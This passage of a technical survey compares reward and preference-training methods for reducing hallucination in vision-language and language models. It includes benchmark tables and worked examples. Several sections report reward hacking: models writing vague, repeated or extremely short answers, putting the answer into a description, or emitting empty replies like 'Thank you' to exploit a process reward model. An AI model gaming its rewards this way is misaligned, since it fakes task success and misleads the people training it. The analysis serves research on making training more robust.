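These gains are surprisingly large for a detector with such doubtful classification results. This may be because PSRD mostly compares several phrases about the same image, which is easier than applying one threshold to sentences about different images. For example, the detector could score every phrase about the park too high and still rank the newspaper above the umbrella.

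In one comparison, the method took four times as long as M3ID, another method that changes decoding. On LLaVA-Next, it lowered the share of hallucinated objects from 7.1% to 4.7%, but the share of labelled objects mentioned also fell, from 55.8% to 45.3%. Because the underlying model doesn't change, these results show the value of searching with an image-based score, not of training on one.

### Answering without the image

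*Vision-SR1* replaces similarity with a test of whether a description contains enough information. The model looks at an image and a question, writes a description, reasons and answers. It then gets the question and the description again, without the image. The visual reward is

$$r_{\text{visual}} = \mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(c,q) = a^*\big]$$

where c is the description, q the question, f<sub>θ</sub>(c, q) the model's answer from the text alone and a* the correct answer. The reward is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A smaller reward for following the required format is added in both passes.

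Suppose the question is "What is the man on the bench holding?" A description that mentions only the man, the bench and the dog will probably earn no reward, because it leaves out the newspaper. The same description could get a high CLIP score, since everything in it matches the picture. This test can therefore catch a kind of omission that CLIP misses.

But the test can also pass false statements. "The man is reading a newspaper, and a blue umbrella leans against the bench" earns the full reward even if there is no umbrella, because the model can still answer the question correctly. The test measures only whether a description is sufficient for one question, and a hallucination elsewhere in the description usually doesn't change the model's answer.

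The visual reward is a single score for the whole description, so it doesn't distinguish between sentences. *Vision-SR1* defines the visual part of the loss over the tokens of the second pass, which contains new reasoning and a new answer but not the description. If the code follows this definition, the visual reward mainly trains the model to answer questions from text. The description would improve only indirectly, or through the separate reward for the answer in the first pass.

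The team compared *Vision-SR1* with Vision-R1, which rewards only the final answer, after training both on the same 47,000 examples. HallusionBench, in the last two columns, uses yes-or-no questions to test whether a model ignores or misreads an image.

| Base model | Average of seven benchmarks, Vision-R1 | Average of seven benchmarks, Vision-SR1 | HallusionBench, Vision-R1 | HallusionBench, Vision-SR1 |
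|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.1% | 48.8% | 67.4% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7% | 52.2% | 66.6% | 68.9% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 46.0% | 49.5% | 74.3% | 75.6% |

The gains are consistent but small. These benchmarks all score answers, and none counts false statements in the descriptions, where the errors this method misses would show up.

The evidence that the model relies more on the image is weaker. The team measured how often a model took what they call a language shortcut, answering correctly although Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't get the answer from the model's description. For the 7B model, the visual reward lowered the reported average rate from 10.1% to 9.8%, but a simple average of the seven published results is 8.7% with or without it. The rate fell from 9.1% to 6.8% on HallusionBench but rose from 10.8% to 13.4% on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world photographs.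 For the 3B model, it fell on most benchmarks but rose on HallusionBench.

The second pass adds fairly little training time. Twenty training steps with the 7B model took about 13 hours, compared with 10.5 hours for ordinary GRPO. The method needs no separate judge, but it needs questions with known answers.

### Comparing word choices with and without extra information

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SARGO*, get a score for each token by giving the model extra information about the image. The model first writes a response in the usual way. It then calculates the probability of each token again, this time with object labels, scene labels and human captions in the prompt. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how much the extra information supports the token:

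$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here x is the image and instruction, z is the extra information, and π<sub>old</sub> is the model that wrote the response. The image is present in both cases, so the ratio doesn't measure how much the model relies on it. The score instead depends on people having described the image correctly.

Suppose "umbrella" has a probability of 0.30 without the captions and 0.06 with them. The ratio is 0.2, which SARGO raises to its lower limit of 1/3. "Dog" goes from 0.50 to 0.75, for a ratio of 1.5. SARGO then divides each ratio by the geometric mean for the response, which is 1 in this example.

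SARGO uses these ratios to give well-supported words more of the reward in good responses and less of the penalty in bad ones. When training should make a response more likely, SARGO multiplies each token's advantage by its ratio. If the response has an advantage of +1, "dog" gets +1.5 and "umbrella" gets +0.33. When training should make a response less likely, SARGO divides by the ratio instead. If the advantage is −1, "dog" gets −0.67 and "umbrella" gets −3.

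A correct detail could get a low ratio if the labels and captions leave it out. If no caption mentions the bicycle, a model that relies too much on the captions may treat the word "bicycle" as suspect.

### A reward that also counts omissions

The advantage itself comes from a reward for the whole response, which combines hallucination with coverage, the share of labelled objects that the response mentions. The hallucination part is 1 − 0.7h − 0.3e, where h is the share of mentioned object types that are wrong, and e is 1 if there is any such error and 0 otherwise. Coverage counts relative to a description that the model wrote before training. For a response that is long enough and not repetitive, the complete reward is

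$$r = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{(1-g\,r_{\text{hall}})^2 + d_{\text{cov}}^2}{2}}$$

Here r<sub>hall</sub> is the hallucination part. The factor g is 1 unless coverage has fallen, in which case it reduces the credit for avoiding hallucinations. The coverage penalty d<sub>cov</sub> is 0.5 if coverage hasn't changed. It falls to 0 if the response adds all the missing objects and rises to 1 if the response loses everything the original description covered.

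Suppose the park photograph has four labelled objects, and the original description mentioned the man, the bench and the dog. Four new descriptions would get these rewards:

| Objects mentioned | r<sub>hall</sub> | Coverage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, bench, dog, bicycle | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Man, bench, dog, bicycle, umbrella | 0.56 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Man, bench, dog | 1.00 | 75% | 0.65 |
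| Man, bench | 1.00 | 50% | 0.39 |

The shortest description contains no errors but gets the lowest reward, which counters the tendency to reduce hallucination by writing less. But the description that includes both the real bicycle and a hallucinated umbrella scores slightly higher than the accurate one that mentions neither, so the reward can favour a new hallucination if a new correct object comes with it.

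SARGO uses the token ratios only when the overall reward and the hallucination part are both above or both below their group averages. In this group, the description with the umbrella has an overall advantage of +0.03 but a below-average hallucination score, so SARGO gives every token in it, including "umbrella", the same small push upwards. When the ratios were used for every response, Qwen3-VL-4B hallucinated 7.4% of the objects it mentioned, compared with 5.8% under the full method.

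### SARGO against one score per response

Li, Zhang and colleagues also trained the same models with ordinary GRPO and the same response reward. In the next table, CHAIR comes from Object HalBench, a test of image descriptions, and coverage comes from AMBER.

| Model | Training | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 55.0% | 10.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | GRPO | 45.3% | 10.3% | 71.5% |
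| Qwen3-VL-4B | SARGO | 34.7% | 5.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 54.7% | 10.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GRPO | 44.7% | 8.3% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | SARGO | 35.3% | 6.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemma3-4B | None | 54.3% | 11.2% | 68.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | GRPO | 47.0% | 9.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | SARGO | 30.7% | 5.7% | 70.2% |

The whole-response reward reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object by 7 to 10 points. Adding token weights reduced it by another 9 to 16 points, and coverage also rose. This is good evidence that SARGO's token weights help, because the models, images and response reward were the same with and without them.

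The result also holds beyond object labels. In another evaluation, GPT-4o-mini checked each sentence against detailed annotations of the image. For Qwen3-VL-4B, 34.5% of sentences contained a hallucination before training, 25.2% after GRPO and 13.7% after SARGO. The difference between the two methods was smaller for Gemma3-4B, with hallucinations in 19.7% of sentences after GRPO and 17.8% after SARGO.

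But the token weights also use information that the response reward doesn't. The reward uses only object categories, whereas the model is given complete captions and scene labels when it calculates the ratios. A caption such as "a man reads a newspaper beside his brown dog" also gives the dog's colour and what the man is doing. Some of SARGO's advantage over GRPO could come from the captions rather than from scoring tokens separately.

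Access to the captions isn't enough on its own. The team also trained Qwen3-VL-4B to imitate its own word probabilities from when it could see the captions, and CHAIR-I barely changed, from 10.3% to 10.1%. When they added this imitation to GRPO, CHAIR-I rose to 11.9%. How the information enters training matters, but a fairer test of token-level scoring would put the same caption information into a single reward for the response, for example by averaging the token ratios.

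### How a model could game these rewards

A reward based on CLIP similarity favours safe statements about the most obvious things in the picture. "A man is sitting in a park" may score as well as a more informative sentence, with less risk of an error. If the sentence scores are added, as in CSR, a model could also raise its total reward by repeating the same content in different words.

Training a detector on hallucinated phrases makes this harder but still leaves an incentive to avoid details that the detector often rejects. PSRD uses its detector to choose among a few phrases and never updates the vision-language model, so its results don't show whether a model would learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Training against the same detector for thousands of steps would be a harder test.

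A model trained with *Vision-SR1* can most easily exploit the reward by putting the answer in the description. "The answer is newspaper" passes the text-only test even if the model guessed the answer from the question. The model can also guess correctly in the second pass, as it would half the time on yes-or-no questions with evenly split answers. A judge that checked the description against the image would catch a false description that happened to lead to the right answer, but it would add the overhead that the method tries to avoid.

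SARGO's full reward also includes a factor that penalises very short or repetitive responses. When the team removed it, Qwen3-VL-4B learned to game the reward by writing extremely short answers. Only 11.0% of its descriptions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 34.7% under the full reward, but coverage on AMBER fell from 76.2% to 58.0%.

On Object HalBench, however, these short answers still mentioned 72.7% of the labelled objects, down from 75.9%. A list of object names can score well on both hallucination and object coverage while leaving out what the objects look like and what is happening. Even a reward that counts omissions can therefore fail to register that most of a description is gone.

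### Better image information or smaller units?

An image-based step score could improve results because of the image information, the smaller scoring unit, or both. CSR's ablation isolates the effect of the image term. Comparing raw CLIP with PSRD's trained detector keeps the phrase as the unit and changes the quality of the image score. SARGO's comparison with GRPO changes the unit but also adds information from the captions. *Vision-SR1* adds a visual reward without dividing the description into steps.

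*VisRAG2.0* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the two changes separately. Its model answers questions about document pages, such as charts and slides. It first records the relevant evidence from each page, then reasons and answers. A perception reward compares the recorded evidence with evidence produced by a larger vision-language model, and another reward checks the final answer. A format reward applies to the whole response.

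In one version, every reward applies to every token. In another, the perception reward applies only to the tokens that record evidence, and the answer reward applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens. Suppose a response has good evidence and the right format, each worth 1, but a wrong answer worth 0. Averaging all three rewards would give every token 0.67. In the second version, the evidence tokens get 1 and the reasoning and answer tokens get 0.5, so the wrong answer doesn't lower the reward for the evidence.

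| Training | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No perception reward | 69.9% | 1.9 |
| Perception reward, applied to every token | 70.9% | 2.0 |
| Perception reward, with each reward limited to its own part | 74.9% | 0.8 |

In this experiment, adding the perception reward improved accuracy by only 1 point, less than the typical variation between the five training runs. Limiting each reward to the relevant tokens mattered more, adding another 4 points.

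The image score mattered more in CSR, but the task was quite different, and CSR used the sentence scores only to select training data. Sun and colleagues also measured answer accuracy, not the share of hallucinated content. Their division is coarse too, since all the evidence tokens share one reward. Their results support separating the evidence reward from the answer reward, but don't show whether scoring each sentence of the evidence separately would reduce hallucination further.

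## Turning step scores into preference pairs

DPO trains on pairs of responses, so it can't use a list of sentence scores directly. A method can combine the scores into one number per response and use that number to choose the preferred response, or it can change the loss or the pairs so that training depends on only part of the text. In one experiment, checking claims separately produced much better pairs than asking for one overall score. Restricting the loss to the faulty parts has also helped, but the added improvement was smaller than the improvement from ordinary DPO.

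### Sum, mean and minimum

Suppose a judge scores each sentence from 0 to 1. Response A has five sentences that score 0.8 and one that scores 0.1. Response B has three sentences that score 0.7.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.1 | 2.1 | A |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.70 | B |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | B |

Summing the scores ranks A higher despite its bad sentence. The bad sentence even raises A's total, which would be 4.0 without it. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would make that sentence lower A's total, but A would still win by 1.1 to 0.6. Preferring A isn't always a mistake, because it also has more well-supported sentences and a reader might accept one error to get them. But if the aim is to reduce hallucination, A is the wrong response to prefer.

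B has a slightly higher mean. Two more sentences scoring 0.8 would raise A's mean to 0.71 and reverse the preference, even though the bad sentence would still be there. Adding good sentences can't raise the minimum. But the minimum is the same for one bad sentence as for four equally bad ones, and a single false alarm from the judge can decide the pair.

### Length bias

A sum of positive scores, such as the one in Calibrated Self-Rewarding, favours long responses because every extra sentence adds something.

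Summing penalties or taking the minimum score favors shorter responses, because each additional sentence is another chance for a penalty or a low score.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, measured a length bias in DPO's log-ratio, which can be used to score new responses after training. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. If a typical token contributes −0.01, a response of 100 tokens scores −1 and one of 50 tokens scores −0.5, whatever they contain. When the team used the sum to pick the best of 64 responses, the selected responses were 7.7 words shorter than average. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens overcorrected slightly, making the selected responses 3.9 words longer than average.

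To control length more directly in the training pairs, they discarded pairs with very short preferred responses until the average lengths of the preferred and rejected responses differed by less than one word. This prevents a general preference for short or long text, although individual pairs can still differ in length.

### What summed rewards do in training

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested summed and minimum rewards in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Their process reward model was trained on human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues. In the summed version, a step's value is its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps, as in the step-level version of GRPO. If each reward is at most 1, the first step of a 20-step solution can have a value of up to 20. In the minimum version, every value stays within the range of a single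 reward.

They illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution that reaches a wrong answer. Its first three steps only set out the approach, and the reward model scores them highly. Summing gives the first step an advantage of +2.54, so training makes this kind of opening more likely and the faulty calculations less likely. The model can then get a higher reward by planning and never calculating. Taking the minimum instead gives the first step an advantage of −0.14 and puts the largest penalty, −0.32, on the first incorrect step.

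With summed rewards, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to around 30%. With minimum rewards, the average reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from rewarding only correct final answers. Adding an answer check for a tenth of the problems raised the minimum-reward average to 53.3%.

These scores come from the best saved version of each model, which matters because taking the minimum only delayed exploitation of the reward model. At training step 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to exploit it with irrelevant or empty responses such as "Thank you." The reward model reads from left to right, so its high score for such a step could not reflect the fact that no solution followed.

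Preference pairs are less exposed to this, because the sum is used only to choose between finished responses, not to credit each step. A fixed set of pairs also can't reward new tricks the model learns during training. A method that generates new pairs every round, such as Calibrated Self-Rewarding, has less of this protection.

The minimum also works better for ranking whole descriptions than for scoring the individual sentences in them. Suppose the four sentences about the park have rewards of +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and +0.5. In the strict version of Cheng and colleagues' rule, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst reward, and later steps get zero. The true sentences about the man and the dog would each get −1.5, the same as the sentence about the umbrella. Like step-level GRPO, this rule suits proofs better than descriptions.

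### What a ranking throws away

Once the scores have chosen a winner, ordinary DPO no longer uses them. The log-ratio of a response with n sentences is the sum of the log-ratios of its sentences:

$$h(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} h(s_i), \qquad \text{where } h(s_i) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x, s_{<i})}$$

Every sentence in a response therefore has the same weight in the update. If B has a higher mean or minimum score than A, training lowers the probability of all six sentences in A, although five of them scored higher than anything in B. It also raises the probability of B's sentences, including any that are false.

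Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mask-DPO* that this happens whenever a response mixes true and false sentences. Some of the misplaced blame should average out over many pairs, but a fixed dataset may offer few chances for that. RLAIF-V, for example, keeps at most two pairs per prompt.

### RLAIF-V: check claims, then rank responses

RLAIF-V leaves the DPO loss unchanged and uses step-level judgement only to build preference pairs. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a language model splits each one into claims. Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the man holding an umbrella?", which a vision-language model answers from the image. If "no" is more probable than "yes", the claim counts as rejected. A response's score is minus the number of its rejected claims, and the response with the higher score becomes the preferred one.

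Four rounds of this training with a 34-billion-parameter judge reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions containing a hallucinated object from 54.5% to 10.5% on Object HalBench. The method also worked when the 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM judged itself, reducing its rate from 19.4% to 4.5%.

Yu and colleagues also compared two ways of judging the responses while keeping the rest of the method the same. When the judge checked claims separately, human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the resulting pairs, and the trained model hallucinated in 20.6% of descriptions. When the judge gave each response one overall score, agreement fell to 66.7% and the trained model hallucinated in 53.1% of descriptions, hardly better than before training. Ties counted as agreement, so even 66.7% overstates how often the evaluators preferred the same response as the judge.

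This is strong evidence that better pairs lead to fewer hallucinations. It is weaker evidence that scoring smaller units reduces them, because the two judges also used different criteria. The overall score came from a long prompt with several quality criteria, while the claim questions covered only truth. A whole-response judge that counted errors would have been a closer comparison. RLAIF-V doesn't test a local loss, so its results don't show whether concentrating the penalty on the rejected claims would help further.

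### RLHF-V: extra weight on corrected segments

In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators corrected the hallucinated segments of a response instead of scoring them. The original becomes the rejected response and the corrected version the preferred one. In the park description, an annotator might change only "holding a blue umbrella" to "reading a newspaper". The dataset has about 1,400 examples, with an average of 2.65 corrected segments per response.

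The team's loss, dense direct preference optimisation, replaces the log probability of each response in DPO with a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\in U} \log \pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{i\in C} \log \pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma\,|C|$$

U is the set of unchanged tokens, C is the set of tokens in corrected segments, and γ is 5. Dividing by N stops long responses from scoring differently just because they have more tokens. In the original park description, "holding a blue umbrella" is 4 of the 34 tokens, or 12%. Weighting those 4 tokens by 5 raises its share to 20 of 50 units, or 40%.

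RLHF-V includes an ablation that uses ordinary DPO on the same corrections. In the next table, MHumanEval (left) uses human judgements of 146 responses. Its questions include 96 from MMHal-Bench (right), so the two results aren't independent. Each figure is the share of responses with the given kind of error.

| Training | Any error | Objects | Positions | Numbers | MMHal-Bench, any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
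| None (Muffin) | 74.7% | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 68.8% |
| Ordinary DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 54.2% |
| Weighted DPO | 55.5% | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 52.1% |

The weights made little measurable difference. The overall improvement amounts to three of the 146 responses, and errors about numbers became more common. Chance could easily explain a difference of this size, although Yu and colleagues read the ablation as showing an advantage for their loss. Much of the improvement over Muffin also came from additional training on ordinary questions about images, which had already lowered the overall rate to 65.1%.

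The small difference is understandable because ordinary DPO already acts mainly on the changed text in corrected pairs. Text before the first correction is identical in both responses, so its contributions to the loss cancel. Shared text after a correction follows different words, so its contributions don't cancel exactly, but they are often likely to be similar. The extra weights therefore had fewer misplaced penalties to remove than they would in a pair of independently written responses.

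The corrections themselves may have mattered more. The team's model, trained on only 200 of them, hallucinated about as often as a model trained on roughly ten times as many human rankings of whole responses from another project. The two datasets also differ in their responses and annotators, so the comparison can't isolate the value of marking segments.

### Mask-DPO: leave out the misleading sentences

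Mask-DPO works with pairs of independently sampled responses, where the misplaced blame is greater. A trained annotator model, ANAH-v2, labels each sentence as correct or hallucinated. The response with the highest share of correct sentences becomes the preferred one, and the response with the lowest share becomes the rejected one. This is the mean of 0/1 scores. The loss then leaves out hallucinated sentences in the preferred response and correct sentences in the rejected one:

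$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{i\in T_w} h(s_i) \;-\; \beta \sum_{j\in F_l} h(s_j)\Big)\Big]$$

T<sub>w</sub> is the set of correct sentences in the preferred response, and F<sub>l</sub> is the set of hallucinated sentences in the rejected one. If a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination and B is the preferred response, training raises the probability of all three sentences in B and lowers the probability of only the hallucinated sentence in A. The other five sentences in A have no direct effect on the update.

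Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 factual questions and tested it on 177 questions about different topics. They also trained a version without the mask, which allows a direct comparison with ordinary DPO. ANAH-v2 scores sentences and its counts are totals for the whole test set, while FactScore scores smaller facts and its counts appear to be averages per answer.

| Training | ANAH-v2: correct | ANAH-v2: hallucinated | ANAH-v2: score | FactScore: correct | FactScore: incorrect | FactScore: score |
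|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 5.95 | 21.29 | 19.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 5.71 | 18.98 | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 5.90 | 18.59 | 25.6% |

Under both measures, ordinary DPO accounted for about two-thirds of the total improvement and the mask for the rest. The mask's 9-point advantage under ANAH-v2 may overstate its benefit, because ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data and the trained model could have learned to satisfy its particular judgements. Under FactScore, which was not used to build the pairs, the mask's advantage is only 2 points.

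The counts fit the argument that penalising true sentences makes a model write less. According to ANAH-v2, ordinary DPO slightly reduced the number of correct sentences, while Mask-DPO increased it by 19%. FactScore also puts Mask-DPO ahead of ordinary DPO, but its count of correct facts barely changed.

On biographies, a task outside the training data, Mask-DPO raised the FactScore from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the answers became much shorter. The average number of incorrect facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2, so the mask doesn't prevent the loss of true content. The ablation doesn't cover biographies, so it is unclear whether ordinary DPO would have lost more.

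The judge used to build the pairs can matter as much as the loss. FactTune, an earlier method that ranks whole responses by FactScore, reached 56.8% under ANAH-v2 and 22.7% under FactScore. Ordinary DPO with pairs ranked by ANAH-v2 did better on both measures, even though FactTune was trained using FactScore.

### SENTINEL: pair the sentences where the error begins

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SENTINEL, a method that builds preference pairs from single sentences. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence of an image description, and two object detectors check the objects in each candidate. A sentence counts as hallucinated if both detectors fail to find an object it mentions, and as correct if both find every object. SENTINEL ignores objects on which the detectors disagree.

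The method pairs a correct candidate with a hallucinated one, adds the correct sentence to the text so far, and repeats the process. For the park photograph, the shared context c could be the sentences about the man and the dog. The preferred continuation s<sub>w</sub> might be "He is reading a newspaper", and the rejected one s<sub>l</sub> "He is holding a blue umbrella". The loss compares only these two sentences:

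$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w\mid x,c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l\mid x,c)}\right)\right]$$

The sentence about the dog is not penalized for the error about the umbrella. Peng and colleagues show that including the context in both responses would not change the loss or its gradient. Their "context-aware" loss is therefore ordinary DPO applied to a different kind of pair.

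For the same reason, SENTINEL has no informative ablation of its loss on the same data. The team instead compared SENTINEL with ordinary DPO trained on 8,600 pairs of complete descriptions, as many pairs as SENTINEL used. They built each pair by choosing a correct sentence at every point for the preferred description and a hallucinated one for the rejected description.

LLaVA-1.5-7B originally hallucinated in 52.7% of descriptions on Object HalBench. Training on complete descriptions reduced this to 10.1%, and training on sentence pairs reduced it to 4.3%. Out of 300 descriptions, about 30 contained a hallucination after the first kind of training and about 13 after the second, a difference probably too large to be chance. The result favours pairs with a shared context, but the complete descriptions also contained far more text and an unusually large contrast between good and bad, so it is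 unclear how much of the gain came from better credit assignment alone.

The argument for intervening early is that hallucinations lead to more hallucinations. When the team removed hallucinated objects from only the second sentence, later sentences contained fewer of them. The team also varied the context from which SENTINEL builds its next pairs. Continuing from correct sentences gave the 4.3%, continuing from the model's normal output gave 8.6%, and continuing from hallucinated sentences gave 14.3%.

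Peng and colleagues use this result to criticise Mask-DPO, in which a correct sentence in the preferred response may follow a false one. The mask removes the false sentence from the loss but leaves it in the context, so training partly teaches the model how to continue after a mistake, which may be less useful than learning to avoid it. The evidence is indirect because the contexts came from SENTINEL's own procedure.

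Most of SENTINEL's benefit came from intervening at the first hallucination. Training on pairs from only that point left hallucinations in 5.3% of descriptions, and adding pairs from later in the corrected description lowered this by 1 point, or about three descriptions.

Leaving out doubtful cases mattered more. When SENTINEL's detectors disagreed about an object, treating it as present gave a rate of 10.3%, and treating it as hallucinated gave 8.3%. A method that builds pairs can skip sentences containing such objects, as long as enough clear ones remain.

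The method also helped a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose rate fell from 15.0% to 4.7%. But the detectors check only whether objects are present, so they can't directly train a model to get colours or actions right. On AMBER, the team reports three hallucination scores for descriptions but not the share of labelled objects that the descriptions mention. GPT-4o-mini rated the LLaVA descriptions as slightly more detailed after training, which is some evidence that they didn't lose much content.

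### Keeping the style the same

A pair can also mislead the model if its two responses differ in style. DPO raises the probability of everything that distinguishes the preferred text, including its vocabulary and sentence structure. RLAIF-V and SENTINEL therefore sample both responses from the model being trained, under the same conditions.

Better preferred responses don't necessarily make up for such a difference. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues gave the model a reference document when it wrote the preferred responses but not when it wrote the rejected ones. This should have made the preferred responses more accurate, but the trained model scored 39.4% under ANAH-v2, below the untrained model's 49.2%. When trained on pairs from InternLM2-7B, a different model, it scored 59.4%, compared with 77.5% when trained on its own responses.

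In RLAIF-V, replacing the preferred responses with human-corrected ones raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 10.1% to 25.7%. For SENTINEL, having GPT-4 rewrite both sentences in each pair in a different style raised the rate only from 4.3% to 4.8%. The effect may be smaller because GPT-4 rewrote both sentences, leaving less difference in style between them.

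## Reinforcement learning with local penalties, compared with one reward per response

Reinforcement learning can use step scores more directly than preference pairs can. The model writes new responses throughout training, and each token can have its own advantage. In the best-controlled comparison, penalising only the wrong words made answers more faithful than giving one reward for the whole response. But other ways of distributing the same judgements did worse than the single reward. Strict 0/1 rewards for complete responses have also reduced hallucination substantially.

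### How BALTO distributes credit

BALTO, the token-level method of Li, Guo and colleagues, trains a model that answers questions from supplied documents. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, judges each answer. It extracts the claims it can check, compares each one with the documents, and copies out the smallest piece of text that makes a claim false. In the paper's example, "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", the figure is the only error, so only "11.4%" gets a penalty. If the judge can't isolate the error, BALTO penalises the whole claim.

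The advantage of each token depends on the number of hallucinated tokens in the answer, N⁻, and the number of faithful factual tokens, N⁺:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the token is hallucinated} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a faithful claim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last group includes text that makes no factual claim and the correct words inside a false claim.

In an answer with 4 hallucinated tokens and 40 faithful factual ones, BALTO gives each hallucinated token −1 and each faithful one 4/40, or +0.1. The penalties add up to −4 and the rewards to +4, so the total is zero. If the answer had 80 faithful tokens, each would get +0.05 and the total would still be zero, so padding an answer with safe facts brings no extra reward. An answer without errors has no penalties to offset, so every token gets zero. If an answer has errors but no faithful facts, BALTO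 applies only the penalties.

Unlike GRPO, BALTO doesn't compare an answer with others to the same question, so it can learn even when every answer in a group contains an error. Li, Guo and colleagues also argue that GRPO becomes unstable when errors are rare. If a share p of answers is error-free, the advantage of a faulty answer is −√(p/(1−p)), which is about −10 when p is 99% and falls without limit as p approaches 100%. But this formula uses the true share, while GRPO uses the share in the sampled group. In a group of eight answers, the advantage can't fall below about −2.65.

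BALTO's rewards aren't strictly limited either, although Li, Guo and colleagues describe all its advantages as lying between −1 and 1. In an answer with 20 hallucinated tokens and 10 faithful ones, each faithful token would receive +2. Such answers should be rare if most text is correct.

### BALTO against one reward for the whole answer

Li, Guo and colleagues compared BALTO with two versions of GRPO. One gives an answer a reward of 1 if it has no hallucinated claims and 0 otherwise, and the other sets the reward to the share of claims that are correct. All the methods used the same judge model and were trained and tested on three datasets. ConFiQA supplies documents that contradict well-known facts, so the model has to follow the document instead of its memory. RAGTruth covers several kinds of task with source documents, and FinLLM-Eval contains financial questions.

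The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. An answer is faithful if it contains no hallucinated claims. It is informative if it makes at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer. FSPO is another method that adjusts the updates to individual tokens.

| Training | ConFiQA, faithful | ConFiQA, informative | RAGTruth, faithful | RAGTruth, informative | FinLLM-Eval, faithful | FinLLM-Eval, informative |
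|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | reference | 40.4% | reference | 34.6% | reference |
| GRPO, 0/1 reward | 92.8% | 93.5% | 89.8% | 55.6% | 90.2% | 39.1% |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 94.5% | 95.2% | 92.0% | 73.8% | 91.7% | 51.1% |
| FSPO | 94.8% | 97.3% | 73.1% | 84.9% | 59.4% | 82.0% |
| BALTO | 97.5% | 96.2% | 98.4% | 71.1% | 92.5% | 57.9% |

Whole-answer rewards alone achieved most of the improvement. On RAGTruth, rewarding the share of correct claims raised faithfulness by 51.6 points, and BALTO added another 6.4. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 450 answers for RAGTruth and 133 for FinLLM-Eval. If those sizes are right, BALTO's advantage is 29 answers on RAGTruth, too many to be chance, but only one answer on FinLLM-Eval.

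The smaller Qwen3-4B shows the opposite pattern. Compared with the same version of GRPO, BALTO was only 0.9 points more faithful on RAGTruth (94.0% against 93.1%), but 10.5 points more faithful on the financial questions (88.7% against 78.2%). BALTO had the highest faithfulness in all six combinations of Qwen model and dataset, and in two tests with Llama-3.1-8B. It therefore leads fairly consistently, but the size of its lead is hard to predict, especially since the tables give one result per setting and don't show how much results vary between runs.

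The model that judged answers during training also scored them in these tests, so some of the improvement could come from learning that model's preferences. Two other measures don't rely on it. On ConFiQA, accuracy based on matching reference answers was 80.2% for the 8B model with BALTO and 74.4% with the share-of-claims reward. A separate judge, DeepSeek-v3.2, preferred the GRPO model's answers to BALTO's in 37.2% of comparisons on both RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. For the 4B model, however, it preferred GRPO's financial answers 57.7% of the time, even though BALTO's were more often faithful.

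### Did the untrained model give better answers?

Li, Guo and colleagues multiply faithfulness by informativeness to get a combined score. By this measure, the untrained 4B model beat BALTO on two of the three datasets, scoring 62.2% against 53.3% on RAGTruth and 57.1% against 37.3% on FinLLM-Eval. BALTO made the answers more faithful, but many of them contained fewer claims.

The comparison favours the untrained model because its own answers are the reference for informativeness, so it automatically scores 100%. A second answer from the same model would often contain fewer claims than the first. If the two answers had the same distribution of claim counts, the second would match or exceed the first in half the cases plus half of any ties. If its second answers were scored against its first, the untrained model would need about 86% on RAGTruth and 65% on FinLLM-Eval to equal BALTO's combined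 scores, and it might well fall short on the financial questions.

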